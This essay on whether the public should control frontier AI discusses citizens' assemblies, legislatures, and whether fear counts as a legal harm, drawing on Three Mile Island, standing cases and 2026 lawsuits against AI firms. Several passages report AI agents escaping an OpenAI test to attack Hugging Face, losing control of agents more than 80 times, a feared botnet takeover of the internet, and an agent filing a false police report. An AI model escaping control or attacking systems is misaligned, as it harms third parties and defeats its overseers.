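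Frontier AI strengthens their answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's test could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No employer or court already had that power, and the damage would reach people who had never used the company's products. If Amodei is roughly right, frontier developers meet Himmelreich's own test for power that needs democratic legitimation, though the maker of a scheduling tool for dentists does not.

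Even so, legitimation does not require direct participation. A legislature could pass a law that sets limits for frontier developers, and Himmelreich could welcome it without changing his other views.

### Do legislatures already provide control?

His charge of redundancy is that we already have institutions for governing AI. Citizens of the European Union, for example, elect the parliament and most of the governments that made its AI Act, and they can elect others if they dislike the result.

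Wielinga and Buijsman respond that laws leave many questions undecided. A law might require companies to watermark everything their AI systems produce. That wouldn't mean the public had decided to let firms replace their translators with AI as long as the translations were watermarked. They think a further democratic decision is needed when no law specifically allows a company to do something that gives it dominating influence over people's lives.

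That asks too much if we apply it widely. No law specifically allows a supermarket to put a greengrocer out of business either, and holding a vote before each such change would be impractical. Usually, when a legislature could stop something and doesn't, it has in effect permitted it. But this is only plausible if the legislature has had a fair chance to consider the matter. A parliament that wrote its labour laws in 1990 did not decide anything about AI translators. The reply therefore works for large, sudden changes, and it supports putting the question to the legislature.

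Legislatures can be slow to take up the question. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. While Congress has been slow to act, others have been making decisions. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) describes how President Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development down. In late September their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump's government calls "morally binding". The next morning the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories.

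Austin argues that the government can now approve any cooperation among AI companies that it likes and threaten to prosecute any it doesn't. The companies are meanwhile setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate testing and incident reporting. They say they modelled it on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin points out that, unlike the stockbrokers' body, it has no federal agency supervising it.

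Austin wants whatever replaces these arrangements to be representative, transparent and accountable. The Accord is not very transparent, since its signatories made their decisions in private meetings. It is a little more accountable than Austin allows, because American voters chose Trump and can punish his party at elections. Austin calls Trump's position undemocratic partly because 86% of Americans in one poll supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI down. But an elected government may defy a poll, and sometimes should. The more serious complaint is that Congress never voted on the policy, and it is hard to hold a president to any rule when he decides case by case which companies to threaten.

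None of this shows that legislatures should be replaced. A legislature can act faster by setting up an agency with the power to respond within days, which is roughly what Amodei now proposes. It can't easily help people abroad, however. Seger and colleagues note that existing democratic institutions work only for decisions that stay within the borders of democratic countries.

### Cost, blind spots and the wrong remedy

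Himmelreich objects that taking part requires time, money and connections, which the people whom AI treats worst have least of. A consultation on an algorithm for unemployment benefits may therefore attract more consultants than people who claim them. *The urban right to AI* (2026) answers that cities already pay for public consultation on roads and buildings, and should spend comparable amounts on consultation about high-impact AI, with more for riskier systems. It adds that cities should compare this expense with the cost of fixing a harmful system later.

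Money solves only part of the problem. Some claimants are too ill to work, and so too ill to sit on a committee. Others may not feel free to refuse an invitation from the office that pays their rent. Those who can attend may do unpaid work that mostly benefits the system's owner. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and keeping a record of their views, so that anyone can check what effect those views had. They also suggest having people help govern a system rather than design it, since governing gives them more control and demands less labour. Where none of this would work, they want officials to find other ways of learning what the claimants need. This is a good answer to a charge of injustice, but in giving it they concede that participation is sometimes the wrong method.

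Himmelreich calls participation morally myopic, meaning that it creates oversights and moral problems of its own. A panel of hospital patients might think hard about waiting times but never consider the low-paid workers abroad who labelled the system's training data. Wielinga and Buijsman would guard against this by guaranteeing representation to disadvantaged groups, because a simple majority can ignore them. However, guaranteed seats help only the groups that someone thinks to include. Legislatures overlook people too, so the objection is a stronger argument against careless participation than for keeping current arrangements.

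His last objection is that people call for democratic AI after hearing about injustices, such as a discriminatory hiring system, that voting won't necessarily cure. I think he is largely right about hiring. If a system rejects qualified women, an enforceable ban on discrimination and a competent inspection will help them more than an assembly would. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that a process in which women had effective representation would probably help, and that participation matters for more than its results. Both points may be true, but they don't show that participation is the best remedy for this particular wrong.

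Philosophers still disagree about the arguments for and against democratic control of AI. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible at first glance but mistaken.

### Lovely's question and Amodei's answer

Lovely and Amodei disagree about what the public gets to decide. In November 2026 Axios reported that rival executives were criticising a view, which it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to "surrender human free will", and said that the need to govern AI democratically was a constant theme of his essays. Lovely replied by asking whether any country's public would choose to build a technology designed to replace its own labour,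 and whether any public would let AI systems improve themselves if it could decide in a referendum or a citizens' assembly.

Lovely expects the answer to be no. The polls Austin cites point to a milder view, since 63% of Americans favour pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. People who support such a pause may still want AI to be developed afterwards.

Lovely's argument about timing is stronger. Amodei has said that joint control by several elected governments would be "the work of years", but has also written that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, the governments will take charge too late to make the most important decisions. Asked in February about Claude's constitution, Amodei said that representative governments might one day have input, but that he wouldn't involve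 them today because legislatures are so slow. Lovely compares this to an imagined entrepreneur who is first to develop nuclear weapons and is merely open to governments having a say.

Amodei's "democratic coordination" also involves less democracy than the name suggests, because "democratic" mainly describes where the AI companies are based rather than who makes the decisions. In his September essay, the term means that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, with help from their governments where the law hinders such agreements.

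On timing, Amodei replies that slowing down would leave more time for public deliberation, and in November he asked for laws that would bind his own company. He also thinks that if democracies stopped building AI, authoritarian states would build it first, and everyone would lose the cures AI could bring. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

If Amodei is right about the authoritarian states, American voters can decide only whether American companies build powerful AI, not whether the world gets it. That makes Lovely's question less decisive than it looks, because a voter who dreads AI might still prefer to have it built at home. But voters can make that judgement, just as countries vote on how much to spend on their own armies without controlling anyone else's. Amodei can argue to the public that the danger from abroad justifies building AI, but that danger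 gives him no special right to decide the outcome.

### Hunting a stag with eight billion people

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, offer a way to involve people on both sides of a border. They compare the race to build AI to Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only if he thinks the others will. Here the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the lead that a company or country gets by racing.

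Suppose a company values a shared slowdown at 10, racing at 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down while any rival races at 0. It should slow down if it thinks the chance that every rival will do so is above 60%. If it has one rival, which it thinks is 80% likely to slow down, it slows down too. If it has four such rivals, acting independently, the chance that all four will slow down is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so it races. If inspections raised its confidence in each of the four to 90%, the chance would be about 66%, and the company would slow down without being forced to.

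Landemore and Tang say this confidence requires verification and a witness that all sides believe. Evaluators inside the companies can do some of the verification, but the companies hire them and choose the limits they test against, so a rival company has little reason to trust their verdict, and a rival government has even less. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly as a more credible witness. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the AI companies and national governments.

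Their argument depends on everyone preferring mutual restraint (the stag) to winning the race alone (the hare). If winning alone were worth 12 to the company, it would race even if it were certain its rivals would hold back. Trump seems to see things this way, telling reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins." A witness's assurance that rivals are holding back wouldn't stop a player with this preference, though evidence about the danger might change that player's mind.

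I also doubt that people chosen by lottery could witness what happens inside a data centre, since they would have to rely on the evaluators' reports. They are better placed to say how much danger is too much. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

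The assembly's independence from governments makes it credible, but also means that no company has to obey it. Governments could agree by treaty to enforce its decisions, but it would then depend on the same governments that Landemore and Tang describe as afraid to be the first to slow down. Democracy Without Borders reports an earlier proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to add an international citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board, or to replace the appointed members with one. That assembly would have had real power, though over only one company.

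An assembly is also temporary. *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers for concentrating on lotteries and deliberation rather than studying lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A trade union or a political party can still be there three years after a company makes a promise, and can press the company to keep it.

### Who should decide what

Christiano's argument applies fully to the decision whether companies may use AI to develop its own successors with little human involvement. Every citizen of the countries concerned will live with the results, and citizens disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. The argument supports making the decision through elections and legislation, and counts against giving it to a new assembly that bypasses the legislature. If a country of 300 million people chooses 300 of them by lot, each person has a one-in-a-million chance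 of real power, and the rest can't vote out those chosen. A legislature may still ask such an assembly for advice, or even promise to follow it, as long as voters can remove the legislators who made the promise.

When an algorithm helps a city decide who gets unemployment benefits, the argument from domination does support a new body, such as a paid panel of claimants that can suspend the system until the council reviews it. The council can pass a general rule, but a civil servant will then make dozens of choices that the council never sees, and those choices may determine whether somebody can buy food. *The urban right to AI* would divide the work much as Collins and Evans do, with residents setting the aims and experts deciding the technical details.

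Consultation is enough for deciding the tone of a chatbot's jokes. The company may learn something useful, its customers may like being asked, and anyone who remains annoyed can use another chatbot. Fiorino's arguments that participation improves decisions and makes people more likely to accept them rarely support more than consultation, because a decision-maker can get both benefits by listening well. Consultation becomes a problem when a company treats it as permission for something much larger. *Power to the People?* (2022) warns that participation organised by private companies "cannot stand in for democratic politics", in which the people hold the final authority.

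Elections and legislation do little for the translator who lives abroad. A global assembly would at least give people like her some representation, and it could embarrass governments that ignored them. But it could only advise governments until they agreed to be bound by its decisions.

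## Whether fear itself counts as a harm

An equal vote gives frightened citizens no more power than calm ones. But they may have another complaint, because fear is a kind of suffering. Someone who lies awake every night for a month worrying about a nearby reactor has suffered, even if the reactor runs perfectly. If her neighbour had kept her awake with a drill instead, few people would doubt that he had harmed her.

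The drill would keep almost anyone awake, though, while the reactor disturbs only people with certain beliefs about it, some of which may be false. Even if fear is a harm, it doesn't follow that frightened people should decide how the technology is governed.

### Broken arms and full payment

Nozick denies that people have a general right to a say in decisions that affect them, but he takes fear seriously elsewhere in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. In a chapter on prohibition, compensation and risk, he asks why the law forbids some acts outright instead of allowing them if the person who commits them fully compensates the victim.

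Suppose a town of 1,000 people lets anyone break another person's arm, as long as the attacker pays for the injury and for the fear the victim felt beforehand. In one year, ten people have their arms broken and are compensated. The other 990 were also afraid that year but receive nothing. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in forbidding acts like this rather than leaving them for attacker and victim to settle. He contrasts them with acts that nobody fears if payment is certain. For example, few people would be afraid of a stranger scratching their car if they knew the stranger would pay for the repair.

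His argument is a problem for anyone who, like Sacks, would rather make AI developers pay for damage than require approval beforehand. People might dread a catastrophe even if they were sure of being paid, and there is no guarantee that they would be. In November 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against the leading AI companies, cites that admission.

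However, Nozick is discussing acts that already violate somebody's rights, such as assault. General fear explains why a society forbids these acts instead of allowing them as long as victims are compensated, but it doesn't turn an innocent act into a violation. He also thinks people who ban a risky activity for their own protection must compensate anyone the ban disadvantages. If a town stops a man with epilepsy from driving, it owes him something for his lost mobility. By the same reasoning, a public that banned a useful but risky AI system might owe something to the patients who relied on it.

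### The price of a fear-day

Governments often use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They put a price on the deaths and illnesses the rule would prevent, including minor complaints such as headaches and coughs. *Fear Assessment* (Adler, 2004) proposes treating fear the same way. Officials would predict how many "fear-days" a rule would prevent and multiply that number by a standard price. They would set the price by interviewing people about how much they would pay to avoid a day of fear.

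Suppose 20,000 people live near a chemical plant, and each spends 30 days a year in fear of it. If each of those 600,000 days of fear is valued as a $20 loss, the total is $12 million a year. A new safety system would cost $10 million a year and prevent deaths and injuries valued at $3 million, so it isn't worth buying if fear is left out. If fear is counted and the system would end all of it, the benefits rise to $15 million and the system is worth buying. If it would end only half the fear, the benefits are $9 million, which is less than the system costs.

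The obvious objection is that counting fear as a harm rewards mistaken beliefs. If a plant is already safe, its customers pay for protection against a danger that doesn't exist. One reply is that the suffering is real whatever caused it. A man who gets headaches because he wrongly believes a phone mast is harming him still has headaches. Adler doesn't want the public's view of a risk to determine regulation, and counts fear as one cost among many.

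I think this reply succeeds, but it has an awkward result. If open days at the plant cost $1 million a year and ended two-thirds of the fear, they would be a better buy than the safety system, although nobody would be safer. That is reasonable when the fear is mistaken. But if the fear is justified, officials who wanted to reduce fear-days would have a reason to reassure people falsely or hide bad safety test results, because residents who don't know about a danger have no fear-days. Fear can therefore be included in the calculation only if officials also have a duty to tell people the truth.

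Pricing fear gives people no power over the decision, since a large enough benefit on the other side will outweigh what they suffer.

### Three Mile Island

The leading American case on fear of a technology is the Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). On 28 March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, had a serious accident. No dangerous radiation escaped, but the governor recommended evacuating pregnant women and small children, and many residents left their homes for several days. The other reactor was shut down for refuelling at the time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the owner to keep it shut until the commission could decide whether it was safe.

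People Against Nuclear Energy, an association of local residents, asked the commission to consider what a restart would do to them. They described anxiety, helplessness, skin rashes and aggravated ulcers. They said a working reactor would constantly remind them of the terror they had felt and of the possibility that it would happen again. They also feared that doctors, teachers and businesses might stop coming to their towns if the area seemed dangerous.

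The commissioners disagreed about whether to hear this evidence, as the appeal judges Wright and Wilkey (1982) recount in *People Against Nuclear Energy v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. A licensing board had advised them to consider it. In December 1980, with one of the five seats empty, they split two to two, which kept the evidence out. After a fifth commissioner arrived, they voted three to two against the residents. John Ahearne, the chairman at the time of the first vote, thought the best way to reduce people's fears was to make sure the plant was safe. Joseph Hendrie wrote that Congress had chosen to have nuclear power "even if it makes some people uneasy". Peter Bradford, who wanted to hear the evidence, pointed out that no other agency had the authority to do anything about the distress.

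The residents sued the commission and won on appeal in 1982, by two judges to one. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, including effects on human health, before making them. Judge Skelly Wright reasoned that health includes psychological health, so the commission had to find out whether the likely distress was serious enough to need a full study. A presidential inquiry had already concluded that the accident's main health effect appeared to be on mental health. The commission argued that distress is hard to measure, but Wright replied that Congress had told agencies to develop ways of considering things they couldn't yet quantify.

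Courts had previously rejected NEPA challenges to jails and low-income housing from people who feared crime or the loss of their neighbourhood's character. Wright thought this case was different because the residents alleged damage to their health after a real nuclear accident.

In April 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower court's decision. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, agreed that health can include psychological health. But NEPA is about the physical environment, so in his view a harm counts only if it follows fairly closely from a physical change. A restart would release warm water and a little radiation, and the commission had studied both. The residents' distress was less direct, because the restart would create a risk of an accident, they would perceive that risk, and the perception would make them ill. Rehnquist wrote that "a risk of an accident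 is not an effect on the physical environment", and that the extra steps made the chain of causes too long.

He pointed out that residents had relatives elsewhere in the country who might also fall ill with worry. If distress about a risk counted, the commission would apparently have to study them too. The severity of the distress made no difference. If the government imposed such strict rules on hospitals that many closed and patients died, those deaths would be terrible, but they would not be environmental effects.

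The end of the opinion matters most for the public's claim to a say. Rehnquist doubted that agencies could separate people made ill by a risk from people made ill by their dislike of a government decision, since both might suffer the same anxiety. He wrote that NEPA was not meant to give citizens a general opportunity to object to policies, and that the "political process, and not NEPA, provides the appropriate forum" for that. He accepted that whether a new technology's gains are worth its risks may be an important policy question, but said that NEPA did not require agencies to study it.

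His worry about telling fear from disagreement is reasonable. A doctor can diagnose an ulcer but can't tell from it whether the patient is afraid of radiation or angry at the government. But the residents of Harrisburg could answer this worry better than people who dislike a proposed jail, because they had just lived through a nearby accident. They were also asking for very little, since NEPA requires agencies to study harms but doesn't forbid them from causing those harms. Even if the residents had won completely, the commission could have studied their distress and then restarted the reactor.

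The Court was interpreting one statute, not deciding whether fear is a harm in general. It said it did not mean to "denigrate" the residents' fears or to suggest that the psychological damage could not happen. It left open what might count in a claim for damages and what Congress might require in a clearer law. In a short separate opinion, Justice William Brennan added that NEPA undoubtedly covers psychological injuries, including those that come directly from what people see or hear. On his view, a resident might have had a case if the noise of the cooling towers had caused them psychological injury.

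### Who can bring a case

The day after the Three Mile Island decision, the Supreme Court ruled against Adolph Lyons. Los Angeles police had stopped him in 1976 over a broken tail light and put him in a chokehold until he lost consciousness. He wanted a court to bar the police from using chokeholds except against people who threatened them with serious harm. By then at least 16 people had died after Los Angeles officers put them in chokeholds.

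Lyons's difficulty was standing, the requirement that a person bringing a case have a sufficient stake in it. Under federal law this usually means showing an injury that is concrete, personal, and "actual or imminent". The Court held by five votes to four that he could sue for money for what the police had already done to him, but couldn't get an order about the future because he had not shown that they were likely to choke him again. His fear that they would made no difference, because the Court considered only whether the threat was real.

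The Court had taken a similar view in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), in which political activists said that the army's surveillance of civilians made them afraid to speak freely. The majority replied that a "subjective chill" was no substitute for a specific harm or the threat of one. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups feared that the government was listening to their calls with people abroad, and some of them paid to travel and talk in person. The Court decided that interception wasn't certain enough to give them standing to sue. It also decided that the travel spending didn't give them standing, because otherwise anyone could gain it by spending money out of fear.

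Such rules make sense because a judge who acts on one person's fear may issue an order that binds millions of others who have no say in the case. But the rules are hard on people who fear something secret. The plaintiffs in *Clapper* couldn't show that the government was listening to them, because the government wouldn't tell them. An outsider who fears what an AI company is testing on its own computers is in much the same position.

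American law does give some weight to reasonable fear when it follows from something that is definitely happening. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people had stopped swimming and fishing in a South Carolina river because a company was discharging mercury into it. The trial judge had found no proof of harm to the environment. The Supreme Court still gave the residents standing because the discharges were real and reasonable concern about them had changed how the residents lived. Their case differed from that of Lyons, who feared something that might never happen again.

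### A waste plant in Newport

English planning law, which also covered Wales at the time, gave fear more weight. In *Newport v. Secretary of State for Wales* (1998), Newport's council had refused permission for a chemical waste plant that frightened local people. On appeal, the planning authorities ruled for the company and ordered the council to pay costs, because they thought fear without evidence of danger could never justify a refusal. The Court of Appeal held that this was a legal error. Genuine public fear can be relevant to a planning decision even if it is unfounded, and on rare occasions it may be enough to refuse permission.

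The residents of Harrisburg would have been better off under this rule, but by less than it seems, because a relevant consideration can still count for very little. In an earlier case about an incinerator in Gateshead, Lord Justice Glidewell said that unjustified public concern could not be conclusive, because otherwise "very little development of any kind" would get permission. The government can also limit what councils do about a particular fear. Under England's national planning policy, for example, a council may not set its own health safeguards for a phone mast that meets international exposure limits.

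One reason to count an unfounded fear is that it can still damage a place. If families move away from a harmless waste plant, the local school loses pupils just as it would if the plant were leaking. The Harrisburg residents made the same argument about their towns. Fear is hard to measure precisely, as are views and the character of a street, which planners already weigh. But their discretion carries the danger that Rehnquist saw, because a council could use residents' fear as an excuse to keep out a hostel or a mosque.

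### Hormones in beef

International law requires more than public fear to justify one country's restrictions on another's trade. In the 1980s the European Community banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, partly because the treatment alarmed European consumers. American and Canadian farmers used the hormones widely, and their governments complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under WTO rules, a member may choose a very high level of protection for its people's health, but it must base its measures on an assessment of the risk.

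The WTO's appeal judges ruled against the ban in 1998 because the Europeans had studies of the hormones in general but hadn't properly assessed the risk from residues in meat. The judges did accept that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists, and that a risk assessment may cover what happens on real farms, where people misuse drugs, as well as in laboratories.

European consumers' anxiety still had some effect. The Americans suspected that the ban was really meant to protect European farmers from competition. The judges rejected this charge, partly because the public was so deeply concerned. Fear thus helped show that the Europeans had acted in good faith, but it couldn't replace the assessment.

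The Europeans kept the ban anyway. From 1999 the WTO let the United States impose extra tariffs on about $117 million of European exports a year, including Roquefort cheese and truffles. European voters could go on avoiding the hormones, but French cheesemakers, who had nothing to do with beef, paid much of the cost. Nozick would have objected to that, and to the fact that the money didn't go to the ranchers who had lost their customers.

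### Suing to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. In their complaint, the nonprofits quote the companies' leaders on the danger and comment, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The leaders quoted include Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and Amodei, who has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%.

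The nonprofits sued under California's unfair competition law, which covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful, including letting AI improve itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. They also argue that the companies are a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that interferes with the rights of the whole community.

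The advocacy groups plead an injury much smaller than the end of the world. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that AI threatens. They have a good legal reason to plead this kind of loss. Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the general public, even without being injured. That year, California voters approved Proposition 64, which limited private lawsuits to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they object to.

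A Californian who is afraid but has lost no money or property therefore can't sue under this law, however good the reasons for the fear. An organisation can sue if it has spent its own resources, as Evans (2023) explained in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*. A doctors' association had diverted 200 to 250 hours of staff time to respond to a health insurer's policy on referring patients. The California Supreme Court held that those hours could count as lost money or property if the association had spent them to protect its existing mission and not to prepare its lawsuit. The loss can be tiny, as long as it is real. Public Citizen knew about the ruling, since its legal blog had reported it the next day in *Diversion of Resources Enough for UCL Standing, Holds California Supreme Court*.

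If a Public Citizen employee spent 200 hours helping libraries protect their computers from stray AI agents, when she would otherwise have worked on drug prices, the lost time would probably count as a harm that lets the nonprofit sue. Spending the same 200 hours lying awake with worry wouldn't count. The rule determines only who may sue, though it seems a strange way to decide that in a case about human extinction. To win, the nonprofits must still prove that the practices are unlawful or unfair and persuade a judge to order a remedy as drastic as a freeze. No court had ruled on any of this when Bot Mutiny reported on the case the next day.

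They would probably have had more trouble in a federal court. In a 2024 case about an abortion drug, the US Supreme Court said an organisation can't "spend its way into standing" by paying for research and advocacy against something it opposes. California's rule is more generous, but like the federal rule, it doesn't count fear as an injury.

### California's own suit

Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control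 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Proposition 64's limit applies only to private plaintiffs, so Bonta doesn't have to show that the state lost money. He can also seek penalties that the nonprofits can't. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

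The nonprofits also rely on real incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, an intrusion into an Australian government health database and a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police. But these happened to other people, and the order the nonprofits want goes far beyond them. Bonta's case fits its evidence more closely. If a company's test environment has leaked dozens of times, a judge can order the company to build a better one without deciding whether AI will destroy humanity. The repeated failures are also evidence that the same thing would probably happen again, which Lyons lacked.

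Part of Bonta's case doesn't depend on future danger. He alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict control when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. If that is true, OpenAI deceived people, including those who never worried about AI.

### After losing in court

Courts and regulators seem to demand more evidence when acting on a fear would give people more power over others. A Newport councillor can take an unfounded fear into account because she must balance it against everything else, and voters can remove her if they dislike the result. European governments needed a risk assessment because their ban cost foreign farmers money, and those farmers had no vote in Europe. Lyons and the plaintiffs in *Clapper* wanted orders that would bind a whole police force or intelligence agency, so judges required a threat that was close to certain. The residents near Three Mile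 Island don't fit this pattern. They wanted only a study, but they lost because of the wording of a particular law and the work that a different reading would have made for agencies.

None of these courts decided whether the danger was worth accepting. Unlike a plaintiff, who has to show that the law gives her a remedy, a voter doesn't have to show anything. A legislature can act on a 5% chance of disaster, or on a small loss spread over 300 million people, even though neither may give any one person a case. Congress could even amend NEPA to require agencies to study distress about new technologies. The nonprofits may therefore lose in San Francisco and still be right to ask for a law. They sued just after the Democrats, who stress the need to regulate AI, won back control of Congress. People who want AI sooner can also ask for laws, and they too have gone to court. Bot Mutiny mentions a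 separate suit alleging that several AI companies illegally agreed to slow down.

Voters can also influence what reaches the courts. Californians elect their attorney general, so if enough of them worry about AI, they can choose one who will investigate AI companies. They also approved Proposition 64, which keeps most worried people from suing on their own.

The political process does not always give people much power either. In 1982, while the case was still in the courts, voters in three counties around Three Mile Island voted by a wide margin for keeping the undamaged reactor permanently closed. The referendum was only advisory, and the commission let the reactor restart in 1985.

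## Whether fear is evidence of danger

The reactor that those voters wanted to keep closed ran until 2019 without a serious accident. That doesn't prove they were wrong to fear it, because a reactor with a one in twenty chance of disaster would probably have run safely too. People have to judge a danger before they know the outcome, and other people's fear may be part of the evidence they have.

Fear is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to feel it when the danger is real. Suppose 10 out of 100 factories are dangerous, and the neighbours fear 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 safe ones. A factory that its neighbours fear then has an 8 in 26 chance of being dangerous, or about 31%, which is roughly three times the 10% rate for all the factories. But if neighbours fear 80% of the safe factories as well as 80% of the dangerous ones, an inspector can't use their fear to judge which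 factories are dangerous.

### Seven dollars to avoid a shock

Sceptics think that fear depends more on how easily people can picture a harm than on how likely it is. In a 1978 study by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and their colleagues, Americans estimated how many people died each year from various causes. On average, they thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, though disease killed about 15 times as many. They overestimated deaths from tornadoes, which make the news, and underestimated deaths from diabetes and asthma.

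People's feelings about a risk can also differ from their own estimate of the odds. A nervous flyer, for example, may accept the statistics on air safety and still be afraid. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) use research from several branches of psychology to argue that this happens often.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee measured the effect in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked students how much they would pay to avoid some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock in an imagined experiment. The median answer was $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. Other students, who imagined a chance of losing $20, would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but the students offered 70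 times that.

Hope had a similar effect. When students could choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, 70% took the money. When they had only a 1% chance of getting whichever they chose, 65% chose the kiss. A patient who longs for a cure may therefore pay as little attention to the odds as someone who dreads a catastrophe.

All these choices were hypothetical, and emotion may not fully explain them. Peter McGraw and colleagues later argued that people can easily calculate 1% of $20 but have no obvious way to calculate 1% of a shock. On either explanation, how much people would pay to avoid something terrible is a poor guide to how likely they think it is.

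The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. In a 2002 article, he described asking law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. For some the risk was one in a million, and for others it was ten times as great, at one in 100,000. Students offered nearly three times as much to remove the larger risk when he described the cancer plainly, but less than twice as much when he described it as gruesome and painful.

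In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein argues that a government should not simply do what a frightened public wants. He wants citizens and officials to deliberate first about how likely the harm is, what precautions would cost, and what new risks those precautions would create. He doesn't want experts to choose the public's values, and he thinks people may still decide, after looking at the numbers, that some risks are worse than others.

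This remedy works best when somebody knows the odds. A toxicologist can tell the students roughly how much cancer a given amount of arsenic causes, but nobody can look up the chance that AI will kill everyone. Sunstein allows for this by supporting special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as the precautions don't cost too much.

### What death counts leave out

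Slovic agreed that people often get the numbers wrong, but he came to think that many experts misunderstood what the public meant by "risk". In the late 1970s he, Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. Students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while fifteen professional risk assessors ranked it 20th and motor vehicles first. The professionals' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year, much more so than the other groups' ratings.

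But the students and League members also estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They were thinking about an exceptionally bad year, in which many of them expected tens of thousands of deaths.

In later studies people rated dozens of hazards on many characteristics, and Slovic found that two groups of these explained most of the differences in the ratings. The first, which he called dread, covered hazards that seemed uncontrollable, involuntary, catastrophic, and unfair in who benefited and who bore the risks. The second covered hazards that were new, invisible, slow to do harm, or poorly understood by science. The more dread a hazard aroused, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Slovic wrote in 1987 that there was "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes to risk.

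Suppose skiing kills 100 people every year, all of whom chose to ski. A chemical plant kills nobody in most years, but once a century it explodes and kills 10,000 people in a town that never agreed to have it and gets none of the profits. Both average 100 deaths a year, but people can reasonably think the plant is worse. The town might never recover from an explosion, whereas a ski resort can survive 100 deaths spread over a season. The townspeople's dread reflects these real differences, but it doesn't show that an explosion is any more likely than the engineers think.

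Fear of unfamiliar things is harder to defend. Caution makes sense when scientists have studied a new technology for only two years, because they may have missed something. But if they have understood it for fifty years and only the neighbours find it strange, that reaction reflects the neighbours' unfamiliarity with the technology rather than a gap in what scientists know.

The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further than Slovic. In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018) and earlier work, she argues that emotions help people notice the moral features of a risk. Sympathy can draw attention to the people who would suffer, and indignation to the unfairness of making them bear the risk. An executive who felt nothing on reading that a product would put 1,000 translators out of work might know how many jobs would be lost without seeing why the losses mattered.

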